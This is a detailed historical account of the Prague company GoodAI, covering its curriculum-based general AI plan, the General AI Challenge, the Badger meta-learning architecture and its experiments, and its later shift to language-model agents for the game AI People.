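# GoodAI's shift from its own general AI architectures to language-model agents and products

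## GoodAI and its first plan for general AI

GoodAI is a research company in Prague that the game developer Marek Rosa founded in January 2014 to build general artificial intelligence. Rosa also runs Keen Software House, the studio behind *Space Engineers*, a game about building and exploring in space. GoodAI began as a project inside the studio. Rosa funded it with $10 million of his own money, which came from game sales, according to The Next Web. He presented the project publicly in April 2015, when it had 15 scientists and engineers, and in July he announced it as a sister company of the studio.

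Most AI systems of the time were narrow. Engineers trained each one for a single task that they had chosen in advance and knew how to measure. A general AI (also called AGI, artificial general intelligence) would have to handle tasks that its engineers did not know in advance. Rosa described such a system in *Marek Rosa*, an interview by prg.ai, a Prague AI initiative that GoodAI supports. He said it can adapt to whatever task it meets, or invent its own task and prepare for similar ones later. He also wrote in early posts that such a system would improve itself.

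*Introducing our general artificial intelligence project with my personal $10M investment* (Rosa, 2015) set out GoodAI's first plan. Researchers would build a computer with the cognitive ability of a smart human, then ask it to design a better version of its own hardware and software. That version would do the same, and ability would grow exponentially. The machine would then take over the inventing, and Rosa listed things it might do, from curing diseases to finding natural laws too complex for people to grasp. He estimated that human-level intelligence was ten or more years away.

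Nearly all the benefit of this plan comes after the first human-level machine exists. Rosa accepted this delay, telling prg.ai that he wanted to pursue general AI from the start, even if the company ended up "completely stuck for the first five years". In *GoodAI One Year Later*, Rosa (2016) defended the choice with the inventor's paradox, the idea that a general problem is often easier to solve than a particular one.

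### Teaching skills in sequence

The chain left open how to build the first machine. *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence* (Rosa and Feyereisl, 2016) proposed teaching it. The paper treats intelligence as a search through the vast number of candidate solutions to a hard problem, and a skill as anything that narrows that search. Its example is a newborn who has to learn to get to the airport. If she tries movements at random, she will almost certainly never arrive. But if her parents teach her to crawl, then walk and open doors, getting to the airport becomes a small step from what she already knows.

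A curriculum is an ordered series of lessons like this, in which earlier tasks prepare the learner for later ones. It relies on gradual learning, the agent's ability to gain skills one after another, building each on earlier ones without losing any of them. The parents can teach the child to walk without knowing that she will one day need to catch a plane. Rosa and Feyereisl saw this as a great advantage because researchers would not have to specify one overall goal for the AI at the beginning.

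The obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. A neural network stores what it has learned in numbers called weights, and different skills share the same weights. Training the network to open doors changes weights that walking depends on, so it may get worse at walking or lose the skill altogether. By the time the agent reaches the airport task, it may no longer have the skills that the task requires.

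Feyereisl, Nikl and colleagues (2017), in *General AI Challenge Round One*, turned these ideas into tests that count steps. Take three tasks, T1, T2 and T3, in order of difficulty. Call the agent A, and write A12 for the same agent once it has learned T1 and T2. It shows gradual learning if

steps(A12, T3) < steps(A, T3),

that is, if the earlier lessons shorten the next one. It avoids catastrophic forgetting if, having learned T3 as well, it can still solve T2 about as fast as before:

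steps(A123, T2) ≤ c × steps(A12, T2),

where c is some constant of the agent. Feyereisl and colleagues concede that passing the first test is evidence of gradual learning and does not guarantee it. The second is only as strict as c is small, and the definition puts no ceiling on c.

### What GoodAI built

GoodAI's first tool was Brain Simulator, a visual editor in which researchers linked modules for functions such as image recognition and working memory into an "artificial brain". By mid-2015, agents made with it could play a Pong-like game from screen pixels and finish a maze game that required several sub-goals. Rosa announced School for AI, a place to teach such agents, in *GoodAI Releases School for AI* (2016). Where possible, each learning task trained or tested one new skill. According to the *School for AI* documentation, a single curriculum could run across two- and three-dimensional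 toy worlds.

The designers soon had trouble telling an agent what its task was. According to GoodAI's *School for AI* web page, this is slow and hard when teacher and agent share no language. The team therefore turned to teaching language early.

GoodAI worked on growing topologies for the learner. These are networks that start small and add units and connections as the problems get harder. The system then has to adjust only a modest number of new weights for each new skill, and its designers don't have to guess the final size in advance. Brain Simulator suited standard machine-learning methods, so the company began a second platform, Arnold Simulator, for networks whose structure changes as they run. In August 2016, Rosa described the growing architectures as first prototypes that were still in development.

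GoodAI also sought help from outsiders through the General AI Challenge, which it opened in February 2017 with $5 million in prize money to be spent over several years. Rosa announced it in *First round of General AI Challenge just launched* (2017). The first round offered $50,000 for gradual learning. At every step, an agent received one byte of data and a reward of −1, 0 or 1, and sent one byte back. It wasn't told when one task ended and another began. Small "micro-tasks" built up the skills needed for harder "mini-tasks" on simple grammars. GoodAI kept the evaluation tasks hidden to guard against agents with hard-coded answers.

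Frank Buss, a programmer who had tried the simplest micro-task by hand and failed, commented under Rosa's announcement that he expected writing a set of micro-tasks able to teach a given mini-task to be harder than writing the AI. Martin Poliak of GoodAI replied that the right curriculum was indeed half of the problem, and that the company did not yet have curricula leading up to some of its hardest examples. The plan had moved much of the difficulty from building the AI to designing its curriculum.

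More than 500 people from 56 countries registered for the gradual learning round of the General AI Challenge, which received 13 submissions, eight of them working agents. GoodAI's *Gradual learning* reports that the best agent solved close to a quarter of the evaluation tasks. Some agents used all 24 hours of their computing time on the first task. Rosa reported in *Results and Evaluation for Gradual Learning Round of the General AI Challenge* (2017) that the jury named no winner and split $7,000 among four finalists. The round did not demonstrate the plan's central assumption, but it is only weak evidence that gradual learning was out of reach, since it lasted six months and one finalist joined two months before the deadline and worked evenings and weekends.

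GoodAI intended to run the round again in 2018 and kept most of the evaluation tasks secret for it. But GoodAI's *Round results* lists only two rounds, and the second was about policy. The two rounds together paid out $22,000 of the $5 million.

### ToyArchitecture

Vítků, Dluhoš and colleagues (2019), in *ToyArchitecture*, describe a working system from the end of this period. They thought that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, needed too much data, was hard to interpret and reused its knowledge poorly. So they built a deliberately simple alternative out of small units in layers. (They call the units Experts, a word with a different meaning in Badger, the architecture to which GoodAI turned in late 2019.)

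Each unit receives part of the input and sorts it into a fixed number of types. It records which short sequences of types have occurred, and how often, and uses this record to predict the next type. It then passes a summary of the recent past, the present and the predicted future to the unit above, which takes that summary as its input and so covers a longer stretch of time. Higher units also send their predictions down as context and their expected rewards down as goals, and the lowest units turn these goals into actions.

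Five small experiments tried out the parts:

- One unit watched a video of 434 frames about nine times over, learned to predict it and could then replay it from memory.
- One unit that listened to a recording of the spoken numbers 1 to 9 got stuck repeating two words. With two more layers above it to supply context, the system replayed the recording correctly.
- Two units competing for the same picture of Pong divided it between them without instruction, one tracking the paddle and the other the ball.
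- Two units, one above the other, learned to find a reward in a grid of tiles and return to it, though in at least one run poor sorting by the units caused the agent a lot of difficulty.
- One unit learned to steer around a race track, either by copying a human driver or from reward alone, and coped with new tracks in the same colours.

The best thing about these results is their variety, since the same mechanism handled pictures, sound and action with little change. Vítků and colleagues acknowledge that the system was "far behind" its deep-learning counterparts, and that a unit had no efficient way to make other units represent information in a form more useful to it. None of the five experiments took an agent through a curriculum, and they still list gradual learning among the big open challenges, more than two years after the framework had made it the foundation of the plan.

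### The place of safety

Rosa wrote in 2015 that general AI carried risks, to be addressed "when the time comes". A year later, one of GoodAI's four working groups was an AI Safety team. Rosa and Feyereisl also argued that gradual learning would make an AI safer. They reasoned that an agent would probably use the skills it had been taught to reach a new goal, just as a child will walk to the airport rather than try to fly, so it would be less likely to find an unforeseen harmful strategy. This argument is reasonable early in the agent's training, but it weakens once the agent explores and improves itself, as the plan's later stages require, because the agent will then have many skills that no teacher chose.

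Most of the company's outward-facing work on safety concerned competition between developers. In 2016 GoodAI proposed the AI Roadmap Institute, an independent body that would collect different groups' plans for reaching general AI and keeping it safe, and put them into common terms so that people could compare them. In 2017 the institute and GoodAI worked on scenarios of an AI race, in which developers neglect safety, or agreements with others, to be first. In the second round of the Challenge, from January to May 2018, entrants proposed ways to avoid such a race. Six of the 59 entries shared $15,000 in prizes (Rosa, 2018, *Solving the AI Race finalists*), and the winning ideas included self-regulation by developers and a guild of AI engineers. GoodAI's own mission was to develop general AI "as fast as possible", which is in some tension with the concern about racing that prompted the round.

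Rosa called the round a first stage and planned to follow it with concrete targets and tests of the proposals' robustness. GoodAI kept publishing on AI policy through 2018. In its review of 2019, it announced its participation in a governance congress in Prague and a third round of the Challenge, this one about Badger. GoodAI's company page now lists the institute and the Challenge as past activities, without end dates. Both seem to have lapsed without a formal close.

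### Commercial work from the start

Rosa planned early on to earn money from the research. Under the business model in the April 2015 post, other companies would put GoodAI's artificial brains into their robots and software and pay royalties. The post also included a promise to look for short-term commercial uses, such as marketing and automating desktop work, as long as they did not harm the long-term mission.

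In July, Rosa (2015) told players in *Announcing GoodAI* that the technology would reach *Space Engineers* and its sister game *Medieval Engineers* "in the next few months". Players would design a brain, put it into a character such as a peasant and train it by reward and punishment. Rosa expected this to help research too, by providing "millions of new teachers". GoodAI's plans for 2020 suggest that the idea had made little progress. They include an experimental game with adaptable characters, "if things go well", whose technology GoodAI might later bring into *Space Engineers*.

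Rosa and Feyereisl wrote in their 2016 framework that it did not focus on short-term commercialisation, though useful applications might come along the way. Yet three months earlier Rosa had announced GoodAI Consulting, a business selling the researchers' know-how to companies. GoodAI's later timeline lists GoodAI Applied in its place. By the end of 2019 GoodAI Applied had built a diamond-selection tool for a jewellery site and a sound classifier for a laboratory of the carmaker Škoda, and had tested software that predicts pressure ulcers at a Prague hospital. That year it also started two companies, GoodAI Solutions for maintenance and inspection in manufacturing and energy, and GoodAI Digital for automating conversations.

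All of these are narrow AI by Rosa's own definition. In *Games Might Filter Out the Need to Try Everything in Real Life*, Kabát (2024) recalls visiting the office in 2019 and getting the impression that the company had shifted towards shorter-term goals. Rosa replied that he had founded GoodAI to do basic research. The record up to 2019 fits that answer fairly well. From the first public post onwards, Rosa wanted income, but he expected the large income to come from general AI itself. The client work ran alongside the research and didn't set its direction.

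### Language models and agents

Large language models (LLMs), which were developed outside the company, later displaced this plan. An LLM is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. In the process, it learns to use language and gains a wide range of other abilities without anyone arranging them into a curriculum. People can also give it a task in ordinary sentences, which the designers of School for AI had not been able to do with their systems.

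An LLM only produces text. An LLM agent is a program that uses an LLM to choose actions, carries them out and feeds the results back to it. Suppose a player types a request for a game character to pick up an axe. The program sends the LLM the request, a description of the scene and a list of possible actions. The LLM picks an action, the game performs it, and the program includes the changed scene in the next input. In the version Rosa described to prg.ai, the character may not be in the mood to obey, and the player then has to flatter or blackmail it.

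An LLM can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a conversation outgrows the window, the program has to leave some text out. The model's weights normally stay fixed during use, so an agent that has been running for weeks can use information from its first day only if another part of the program has stored it and put it back into the window.

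## The Badger architecture, its training problems and its later versions

In December 2019 GoodAI published Badger, an architecture for meta-learning, in which training makes a system better at learning new tasks. ToyArchitecture had used hand-written learning rules, and GoodAI now wanted training to find them. In *Badger architecture and learning procedure*, Rosa (2019) recalled that the company had begun with only a vague idea of what to do. After five years of trying different architectures, it had decided it wanted an agent that adapts quickly. He named the architecture after the honey badger, whose problem-solving he admired.

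### How Badger works

A Badger agent consists of many small neural networks called experts. They share one policy, the set of weights that determines what an expert does with its inputs. Each expert has its own memory state, a list of numbers that changes as the expert works.

The inner loop is the agent's lifetime. At every step, each expert combines its state with whatever it observes and the messages that other experts have sent it. It then updates its state and sends messages of its own. In symbols, for any one expert:

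(h′, s) = f(h, x, m; θ)

Here h is the expert's state, x its observation and m the messages it receives, while h′ is its new state and s the messages it sends. All experts share the weights θ, which do not change during the inner loop, so anything the agent learns in its lifetime must be stored in the experts' states.

The outer loop is the slower training that changes θ. It runs the agent through a whole inner loop, measures how badly it did, L(θ), and adjusts the weights a little. With gradient descent, the usual method for neural networks, the update is

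θ → θ − η∇L(θ),

where ∇L(θ) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest and η is a small step size. The agent then starts again on another task.

In a guessing game like the one GoodAI used in its experiments, experts A, B and C each control one number, and the hidden targets are 2, −1 and 1. Only A receives the error, which is the average squared distance from the targets. The first guess is (0, 0, 0), with an error of 2. A raises its number to 1, and the error falls to 1. B then raises its number to 1, and the error returns to 2. A passes this result to B, which stores in its state that up was the wrong direction. B then tries −1, and the error falls to 2/3.

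All three experts have the rule "turn back if the error rose" because it is in θ. Only B's state records that B should go down. The outer loop repeats the game with many different targets, so weights that always produced 2, −1 and 1 would fail in the next game. Training therefore favours a search method over any fixed answer.

An ordinary neural network learns by changing its weights and normally stops learning when training ends. A trained Badger agent's weights stay fixed, but it continues to learn by changing its internal states. Its designers can also enlarge it by copying experts, whereas an ordinary network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs. In a team of separate agents, each agent acts in the world directly and may have its own policy and goals, but Badger's experts share one goal and interact with the outside world only through the agent they belong to.

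### Why GoodAI expected general AI from it

GoodAI argued that a single expert is too small to store the solutions to many tasks. Training could spread those solutions across the experts if each had its own weights, but they all share one policy. The researchers therefore expected the outer loop to find a general way of coordinating experts, which the inner loop would use to solve the individual tasks. Adding experts would then give the agent more capacity without retraining. Part of the agent's way of learning would also be stored in the experts' states, so the agent might be able to improve how it learns, which would restore the self-improvement in Rosa's first plan.

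GoodAI's researchers also hoped the training tasks could stay simple, since people can program even though humans did not evolve to do it. They therefore looked for a "minimum viable environment", the simplest set of tasks that would still force a general ability to develop.

The weak step in the argument is the inference that a small policy will be general. Sharing weights limits memorisation, but a small policy trained on only one kind of task can still be specific to that kind. GoodAI's researchers themselves also objected that training might never converge on the right policy, and that the outer loop could multiply the computation required by 100 to 1,000, because every update requires a lifetime of steps. They replied that all meta-learning requires this extra computation and that a good learning method would justify it.

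Maciej M., a commenter on Rosa's post, compared Badger to the blackboard systems of earlier decades, in which several programs cooperate through a shared store of messages. Rosa answered that people had designed the coordination in those systems, while Badger would learn it. Maciej M. then argued that the designers would still have to specify what counts as success, and that learning mechanisms "will not emerge magically". Rosa agreed that the outer loop needs some measure of success, and proposed the time an agent takes to adapt to new tasks. He also hoped that the experts would learn to create their own goals, but he had not yet demonstrated this.

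Rosa doubled his yearly funding for the company and planned to hire ten researchers. GoodAI applied for a patent on the core of the technology, which it called "the most likely way AGI will be created in the future". The prototypes at the time were, in Rosa's words, "very basic proofs-of-concept, realized on toy tasks".

### The first experiments

In one experiment, an agent made up of three experts had to guess three numbers, and only one expert received the error. When training scored only the guess at step 20, the agent swung its outputs back and forth and hit the targets at the last moment. When training rewarded speed, it moved to the targets quickly and stayed there. In both cases it adapted to new targets without changing its weights, as the design intended.

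Another experiment varied how many numbers the agent had to guess. GoodAI compared the agent with chance and with a solution that puts the same average value on every output. An agent trained on three numbers did best on three, but it still beat both baselines on other counts. Training on three to six numbers gave good results on fewer numbers and some success up to ten, the most the researchers tried. The training had to start with a phase in which the outputs' addresses rarely changed, because without it the agent got stuck at the average-value solution.

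These results show that identical experts can adapt together and handle a problem of a different size. However, GoodAI's researchers compared them only with simple baselines, not with other learning systems. They also conceded that the trained policies were probably very specific to their tasks and would not work outside them, whereas the case for general AI required policies that work across tasks.

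### Why identical experts are hard to train

The worked example assumed that A, B and C take turns. But B and C have the same weights, so if they start in the same state and receive the same inputs, they will keep computing the same states and outputs. They can diverge only if their inputs differ, and training has to find weights that turn this difference into a division of labour.

Šimánek (2020), in *Trainability of Badger*, examined the problem in Micro-Badger, a version with random connections between the experts. On the guessing game, the error fell in steps separated by long plateaus. The agent first produced only zeros, then the same non-zero number everywhere, and then learned the numbers one by one. Šimánek attributed the plateaus mostly to symmetry. When both the experts and the numbers are interchangeable, many changes to the weights look equally good, so the gradient gives training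 almost no direction.

Šimánek also measured how much the state of one expert reveals about the state of another. This overlap stayed level for a while and then fell, and training left the plateaus only once the experts had become more diverse. Giving each expert its own output weights removed the first plateau, but it meant that the designers imposed the differences between experts instead of the agent learning them. Changing the formula for updating the states also worked, though he could not explain why.

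He found that on the guessing game, each additional expert contributed less new information, and beyond some number, more experts would only slow training. This counts against the hope that agents would improve as they grew. In 2019, however, GoodAI had seen performance on a related task keep improving with more experts than the agent had trained with. The benefit of adding experts therefore seems to depend on the task.

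### The goals for 2020 and the results

GoodAI's first goal for 2020 was to make Badger easier to train. It also planned to run standard benchmarks and show that Badger either beat other models or learned tasks that they could not.

The best evidence for sharing a policy came from simulated robot arms. In *Benefits of modular approach*, Vítků (2020) gave each of an arm's five segments its own expert and trained the arm to reach a target. Experts with shared weights did worse than experts with separate weights or one network controlling the whole arm. They could not communicate and had no information about which part of the arm they controlled. But the shared policy worked on arms of other lengths without retraining. The single network cannot do this because its inputs and outputs would not fit an arm of a different length, and with separate weights it is unclear which weights a new segment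 should get.

Vítků then let the experts exchange messages in branching robots with several targets. Experts did better when they communicated only with neighbouring segments than when they all communicated with each other. A policy trained on 8 segments still worked reasonably well on 30, so it generalised to a larger body, though the task of reaching for targets stayed the same.

*Learning in Badger experts improves with episodic memory* (Andersson, 2020) addressed another difficulty, that an expert has to learn to remember, communicate and act all at once. Andersson added a table that stores the expert's past inputs and states and returns those most similar to the present ones. In a single-expert test on a standard set of handwritten digits, read seven pixels at a time, accuracy rose from 90% to 96%. With several experts on the guessing game, the memory made learning more reliable and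 reduced the training needed.

*Review of 2020 & Plans for 2021* (Rosa, 2021) reported neither easier training nor a win on a standard benchmark. Rosa wrote that the biggest challenges were still ahead, the first being to "demonstrate learning inside the inner loop". He concluded, "Vanilla Badger architecture is not enough".

In 2019 GoodAI had counted learning in the inner loop among its early results. The later statement is compatible with that if it uses "learning" in a stricter sense, though it looks like a retreat. In the guessing game, the outer loop has already taught the agent how to search for numbers, and the inner loop only finds the particular numbers. GoodAI later asked applicants for its research grants how to prove that adaptation to a new task happens in the inner loop and not "thanks to the outer loop". After a year of work, GoodAI had not settled whether Badger agents had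 learned to learn or had only learned to play one kind of game.

### Manual Badger and the 2021 roadmap

Rosa himself responded by dropping the outer loop. During a stay in Italy in 2020, he began programming what he called Manual Badger, in which the designer writes the agents' first rules and lets the population evolve. *My experiments with the evolutionary dynamics of sexual selection* (Rosa, 2021) describes a grid of agents that choose mates with similar genes, which he displayed as colours. Distinct species formed within 1,000 steps, and their borders were sharper when seas and narrow land bridges divided the map. In one run without the map, all the genes drifted to zero, but Rosa could not reproduce this result.

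He was interested in how preferences inside a population can outweigh outside pressures, so that the system in a sense chooses its own goals. In the basic version, though, the genes affected only the choice of mate. The agents had no task to learn, so the experiments could not show whether such a system would ever solve one.

In its research roadmap for 2021 and 2022, GoodAI (2021) kept both approaches. It named four areas: learning to learn, lifelong learning (the gradual learning of the first plan), self-invented goals, and generalisation to new problems. "Automatic" Badger, in which training finds the policy, had split into five branches:

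- Beyond-Backprop Badger aimed to replace the whole hand-designed procedure by which a network learns. GoodAI was still developing a minimal working agent.
- Plasticity Badger worked on learned rules for changing the connections in a network, starting from other researchers' results, which GoodAI had reproduced.
- Cellular Automata Badger put the experts on a grid where they communicate only with their neighbours.
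- Koopman Badger used a mathematical description of how training unfolds to improve a learned training method. GoodAI reported that it generalised significantly better to new tasks.
- Attention Badger let experts choose which others to read from, but its cost grew with the square of their number.

GoodAI also said that Badger had a lot in common with work by Louis Kirsch and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who had built a network of small identical units that learn a learning procedure. At the end of the roadmap, GoodAI looked forward to agents that would be useful beyond playing computer games or the "generation of pretty pictures and sensible prose". Within two years, Rosa's work centred on language models.

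### Grants

GoodAI also paid outside researchers to work on questions related to Badger. GoodAI (2020) announced a fund of $300,000 in August 2020. The first grant went to Tomas Mikolov and his team to research how new behaviour arises in evolutionary algorithms. GoodAI then doubled the budget because it received more interesting proposals than expected. According to VentureBeat's *GoodAI aims to fund research on fundamental AI challenge*, the money came from Rosa. The total had passed $777,000 by January 2022 and reached $900,000 according to Rosa's review of that year.

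GoodAI announced one of its later grants in *Scalable Environment for Artificial Intelligence and Cumulative Culture* (2022). It went to Jakob Foerster of the University of Oxford for work on simulated worlds in which learning agents might build up a culture. GoodAI's grants led to at least eight papers, on subjects from robot hands to generating game content. The funding seems to have supported research related to Badger more than the architecture itself.

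### Memetic Badger

From the second half of 2021, GoodAI's researchers concentrated on memetic Badger, as Rosa reported in *Review of 2021 & Plans for 2022* (2022). The biologist Richard Dawkins used "meme" to mean an idea or habit that spreads by imitation. In memetic Badger, the memes are pieces of data and algorithms that spread and evolve among agents. Rosa was inspired by the progress of science, which has changed human abilities enormously in a few thousand years with no apparent change in human genes. GoodAI hoped knowledge would accumulate in the same way in an endless inner loop.

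Guttenberg and Rosa (2021) had already tested the basic mechanism in *Bootstrapping of memetic from genetic evolution via inter-agent selection pressures*, using 1,024 small networks on a grid. At every step, each network picked one message from its memory of what its neighbours had sent, and sent one of its own. Occasionally, a network "promoted" a neighbour whose messages it had often picked. The promoted network then copied its weights, with small mutations, over those of another neighbour, so messages could influence which networks survived.

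In three runs of 10,000 steps, 16 to 43 different messages each reached more than 40 copies. When promotion was random, at most one did. In a run of about 300,000 steps, new messages kept appearing while some old ones survived for 50,000 steps. Guttenberg and Rosa valued this because evolution in a computer often ends with one variant taking over, and an agent that never stops learning needs continuing novelty.

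They then gave the agents a simulated two-legged robot to control. Selecting agents for good walking improved their walking, but selecting them for their messages made almost no difference to it. This is only weak evidence that memes don't help, because the agents had no way to put anything about their walking into a message. The task also never changed, so even the weights, which evolved more slowly, had time to absorb anything useful. Guttenberg and Rosa proposed changing both conditions.

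*Research Diaries* (2023) describes GoodAI's later simulations, in which the memes were more capable. Each agent in a flat world carried 5 to 10 memes, and each meme was a neural network with about 1,000 weights. The memes voted on what the agent should do. When two agents came close, a meme could pass from one to the other. An agent that failed to find enough food died along with all its memes, so memes that worked well together were more likely to survive.

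*Review of 2022 & Plans for 2023* (Rosa, 2023) reported large groups of agents that moved in a coordinated way and used energy better than single agents did. The simulation software could run 100,000 agents at more than 30 steps per second, though GoodAI's published video shows 5,000. GoodAI gave no measurements of the groups' advantage and no comparison with other methods. It also did not report that the agents had learned any task beyond survival, although its roadmap had named "practical tasks" as the next stage. Unlimited growth in complexity, the purpose of the work, was still a goal for 2023.

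### What became of each line

| Research line | Last dated sign | Ending |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic Badger | Cellular-automata post, July 2021; paper on learned training methods, 2022 | No announcement; memetic Badger took over as the focus |
| Manual Badger | Rosa's simulations, January 2021; tests of parallel computing for *Space Engineers*, 2021 | Continued as memetic Badger |
| Memetic Badger | Research post, February 2023; Rosa's plan, April 2023 | No announcement |
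| GoodAI Grants | Award to Foerster, October 2022 | GoodAI announced a halt |

Only the grants are documented as having stopped. GoodAI says on its grants page that it is "currently not providing new grants", though it still accepts speculative applications. The cellular-automata work last appears in GoodAI's *Research Diary* (2021), which presents agents that copy or transform a pattern and calls this "only the first step towards general AI".

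Work on Memetic Badger seems to have tapered off while its developers were still optimistic. In February 2023 they wrote that they had found "a couple of missing pieces" and hoped for stronger results in the coming months. Two months later Rosa still planned to continue, but he was spending most of his time on language-model characters for a game. No published result had shown that the idea could do useful work, though none appears to have refuted it.

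GoodAI's *Badger Architecture* page still describes Badger as "the unifying framework for our research", next to blog posts from 2026 about drones, which some of the Badger researchers now work on. Similar research continues elsewhere, with no apparent connection to GoodAI. *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) describes simulations at Harvard's Kempner Institute in which agents evolved without explicit goals, in a world that held 10,000 of them. The agents came to gather resources over long distances, and large, stable environments were key to this. GoodAI's researchers had also concluded from their simulations that scale matters for cultural evolution.

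## Marek Rosa's reasons for moving to language models

GoodAI started using language models in a video game while its researchers were still working on Badger. Preliminary work on the game, then called AI Game, began in late 2019, and in its plans for 2020, GoodAI did not link the game to language models. By January 2022, a team of ten had gone through many prototypes and built its own AI engine. Rosa wrote that the game was "starting to be entertaining" and that he would expand the group working on language models.

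### How the AI Game prototype worked

GoodAI's *The Future of AI in Games* (2022) is the transcript of a talk that Rosa gave to game developers in Prague that year. In one demonstration, a player typed messages to a non-player character (NPC, a figure that no human controls) who believed he was Zeus. The player called him a loser, and Zeus decided to kill the player. Nobody had scripted this. The program repeated three steps:

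1. It described the character's personality, his surroundings, past events and earlier dialogue in text.
2. It sent this text to an LLM, which continued the story by a few sentences, much as it would continue a novel.
3. It parsed the continuation, picking out speech, thoughts and actions, and matched the actions to ones that the game could perform.

The character's new thoughts and actions then went into the next description. The matching was necessary because an LLM's training text describes far more actions than any game contains. For example, the LLM might have a character go fishing when the game has no fishing animation.

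Rosa also showed the loop failing. An NPC called Petra was carrying a gold ingot and some honey. The player admired the ingot and asked for it. Petra agreed, but threw him the honey (characters in the game hand things over by throwing them). When he told her he wanted the gold, not the honey, she picked up the honey and threw it again. Petra's reply was fine, but her action did not match it. The player's correction only added another line to the next description, and nothing in the loop as Rosa described it checked that Petra's reply and action referred to the same object.

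When the loop worked, it could coordinate several characters. For example, a player asked a merchant for a sunflower, which the merchant did not have. He sent another character for a seed, a farmer planted it and fetched water from a well, and the merchant delivered the flower.

Rosa described several limits of the models. They made things up, so a character might send the player to a river on an island that had none. They had no memory between queries, which Rosa considered the biggest limitation, and they did not get better at a task by repeating it. By his figures, the input held only 2,000 to 4,000 characters of text, so older dialogue dropped out, and sometimes the character's personality did too.

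Running the models would also cost about $1 per player per hour, which Rosa considered too much for a release. That estimate assumed that the program queried the LLM mostly during dialogue. If the LLM controlled the characters all the time, with a query every one to five seconds, he thought the cost might reach $10 an hour. In *AI People Alpha Officially Released!*, Rosa (2024) later announced a $10 monthly subscription with a limited number of credits, which restricted how much subscribers could play.

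Rosa argued that the game was an incremental path to general AI because every problem it involved would also arise in developing general AI. He said it needed the same technology as a new agent that could operate a web browser on request. Mistakes also mattered less in a game, since at worst they would make the character look stupid.

The argument is plausible for memory, planning and connecting words to objects, but some of the game's requirements lead away from general AI. In GoodAI's *Forbes Interview with Marek Rosa* (2023), a translation from the Slovak edition, Rosa conceded that the game "detracts a bit" from the long-term goal because the characters had to overreact to be fun. He saw it as an advantage that developers could "hack around" the models' limits inside a game, but he did not address the objection that such fixes can improve the game without making the agent any more general.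 A special rule that stops Petra from confusing honey with gold would be one example.

### The argument of January 2024

In January 2024, Rosa, in *My review of 2023 & Plans and predictions for 2024*, answered someone who had asked whether GoodAI had abandoned general AI. His answer was "a resounding no". For many years, he wrote, he had not believed much in deep learning, because he thought its models could neither generalise nor keep learning. While working on AI Game in "2021/2022", the company realised that an LLM could serve as the reasoning engine of an agent. His case for changing course rests on four premises:

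1. GoodAI's own architectures were in their infancy, at technology readiness level (TRL) 2 to 3.
2. Continuing with them risked taking another 20 years, while LLMs flourished.
3. LLMs already worked, and a strong academic and industrial ecosystem was growing around them.
4. Designers could find out what LLMs lacked and design around it, for example by adding long-term memory.

GoodAI could therefore continue on its original path or adapt, and Rosa chose to adapt.

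GoodAI's Badger architecture can fairly be placed at levels 2 to 3 of the technology readiness level (TRL) scale, which cover a formulated concept and its first experimental proof. The scale runs from 1, where researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, where a technology has been proven in operation. Badger's experiments stayed with toy tasks and simulations. In November 2022, Rosa said in his prg.ai interview, *Marek Rosa*, that GoodAI could not yet prove its vision correct.

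But low readiness is normal for basic research, and Rosa had founded the company prepared to be stuck for years. His comparison with LLMs is also uneven, though he does not discuss this. LLMs were mature as text predictors, but GoodAI had designed its own architectures to be general agents, and LLMs were at an early stage in that role too, as Petra's honey shows.

Rosa gives no calculation for the 20-year figure and presents it as a risk, not a forecast. His earlier estimates were shorter. Radio Prague International's *GoodAI's Marek Rosa Part 1* reported a roadmap for reaching general AI in as little as ten years. When Forbes asked him about the ten-year deadline in April 2023, Rosa said GoodAI could still meet it, thanks to GPT systems that others had invented.

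GoodAI had no measured rate of progress from which to derive a date. At the start of 2021, Rosa said Badger had yet to demonstrate learning in the inner loop, open-ended learning, lifelong learning without forgetting, and parallel learning. The number 20 is therefore unsupported, but the argument depends only on the wait being long and uncertain, which Badger's history does support.

At a conference on general AI, Laub noted that LLMs had gained surprising abilities when researchers scaled them up, and asked whether other AI techniques might do the same (*Impressions and Links from MlPrague 2023 & AGI 2023*, 2023). If so, Badger's modest results would be a poor guide to what a much larger version could do, which is a reason not to give up on it.

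In his 2022 talk, Rosa cited an estimate that training GPT-3, the LLM OpenAI had released in 2020, cost $10–20 million. GoodAI could hardly have afforded that. By April 2023, Rosa had put $12–14 million into the company in total, and development cost about $2 million a year. These figures are a better reason to use other companies' models than the 20 years, though Rosa did not include them in his argument.

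Besides choosing either memetic Badger or language models, GoodAI could divide its effort between them, as it had been doing. In January 2022 Rosa planned to keep memetic Badger as the focus of research while the language-model group grew, and in April 2023 he still planned to develop both.

The need for funding may explain why it did not last. In spring 2023 Rosa was looking for $10–20 million from investors, who would probably have preferred a product to a second line of basic research. However, he does not give this reason in the January 2024 post. He had also seen a way to combine the two lines. In the 2022 talk, he hoped that many LLM characters with memories would develop abilities as a society that no single character had, and that this could lead to general AI. The idea is close to memetic Badger, with LLMs in place of small networks.

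**LLMs already worked.** This was only partly true of agents in 2022, as Rosa's own list of limits shows, but later events have supported his view. In his review of 2025, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about LLMs, named coding and search as the two breakout uses of agents, with coding much bigger than search. Rosa had described a coding agent to Forbes in April 2023, one that writes a program, runs it and has the LLM correct it if it fails. LLMs have improved further in 2026, and GoodAI's earlier architectures never produced anything as useful.

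The ecosystem was less clearly an advantage, because it also meant that GoodAI would have many larger competitors. In 2024 Rosa had treated it as a reason to pursue general AI by another route, but a year later he treated it as a reason to leave the foundational work to others. In *My review of 2024 plans and predictions*, Rosa (2025) wrote that so many companies now worked on LLMs and the infrastructure for them that GoodAI could move to the "second stage" of its mission, applying AI to help humanity.

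**Adding what LLMs lack.** Rosa had already said in his 2022 talk that GoodAI could add long-term memory and other missing abilities on top of language models. After OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, he told the Slovak newspaper Hospodárske noviny that the model lacked autonomy but that developers could add it by putting the model inside another system, according to the translation in GoodAI's *The Tipping Point* (2023). In GoodAI's *It writes essays, makes up jokes, draws* (2023), another interview with Forbes, he listed visual input, control of tools, long-term memory and goals as the missing pieces.

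GoodAI's *Introducing our work on general-purpose LLM Agents* (2023) describes how the company tried to supply some of them. The surrounding program gives the LLM a goal and prompts it for a plan. It splits a long plan into smaller tasks until each one consists of actions the game can perform. If the plan fails, the agent revises it. The program retrieves memories from a database by context, recency, importance and relevance.

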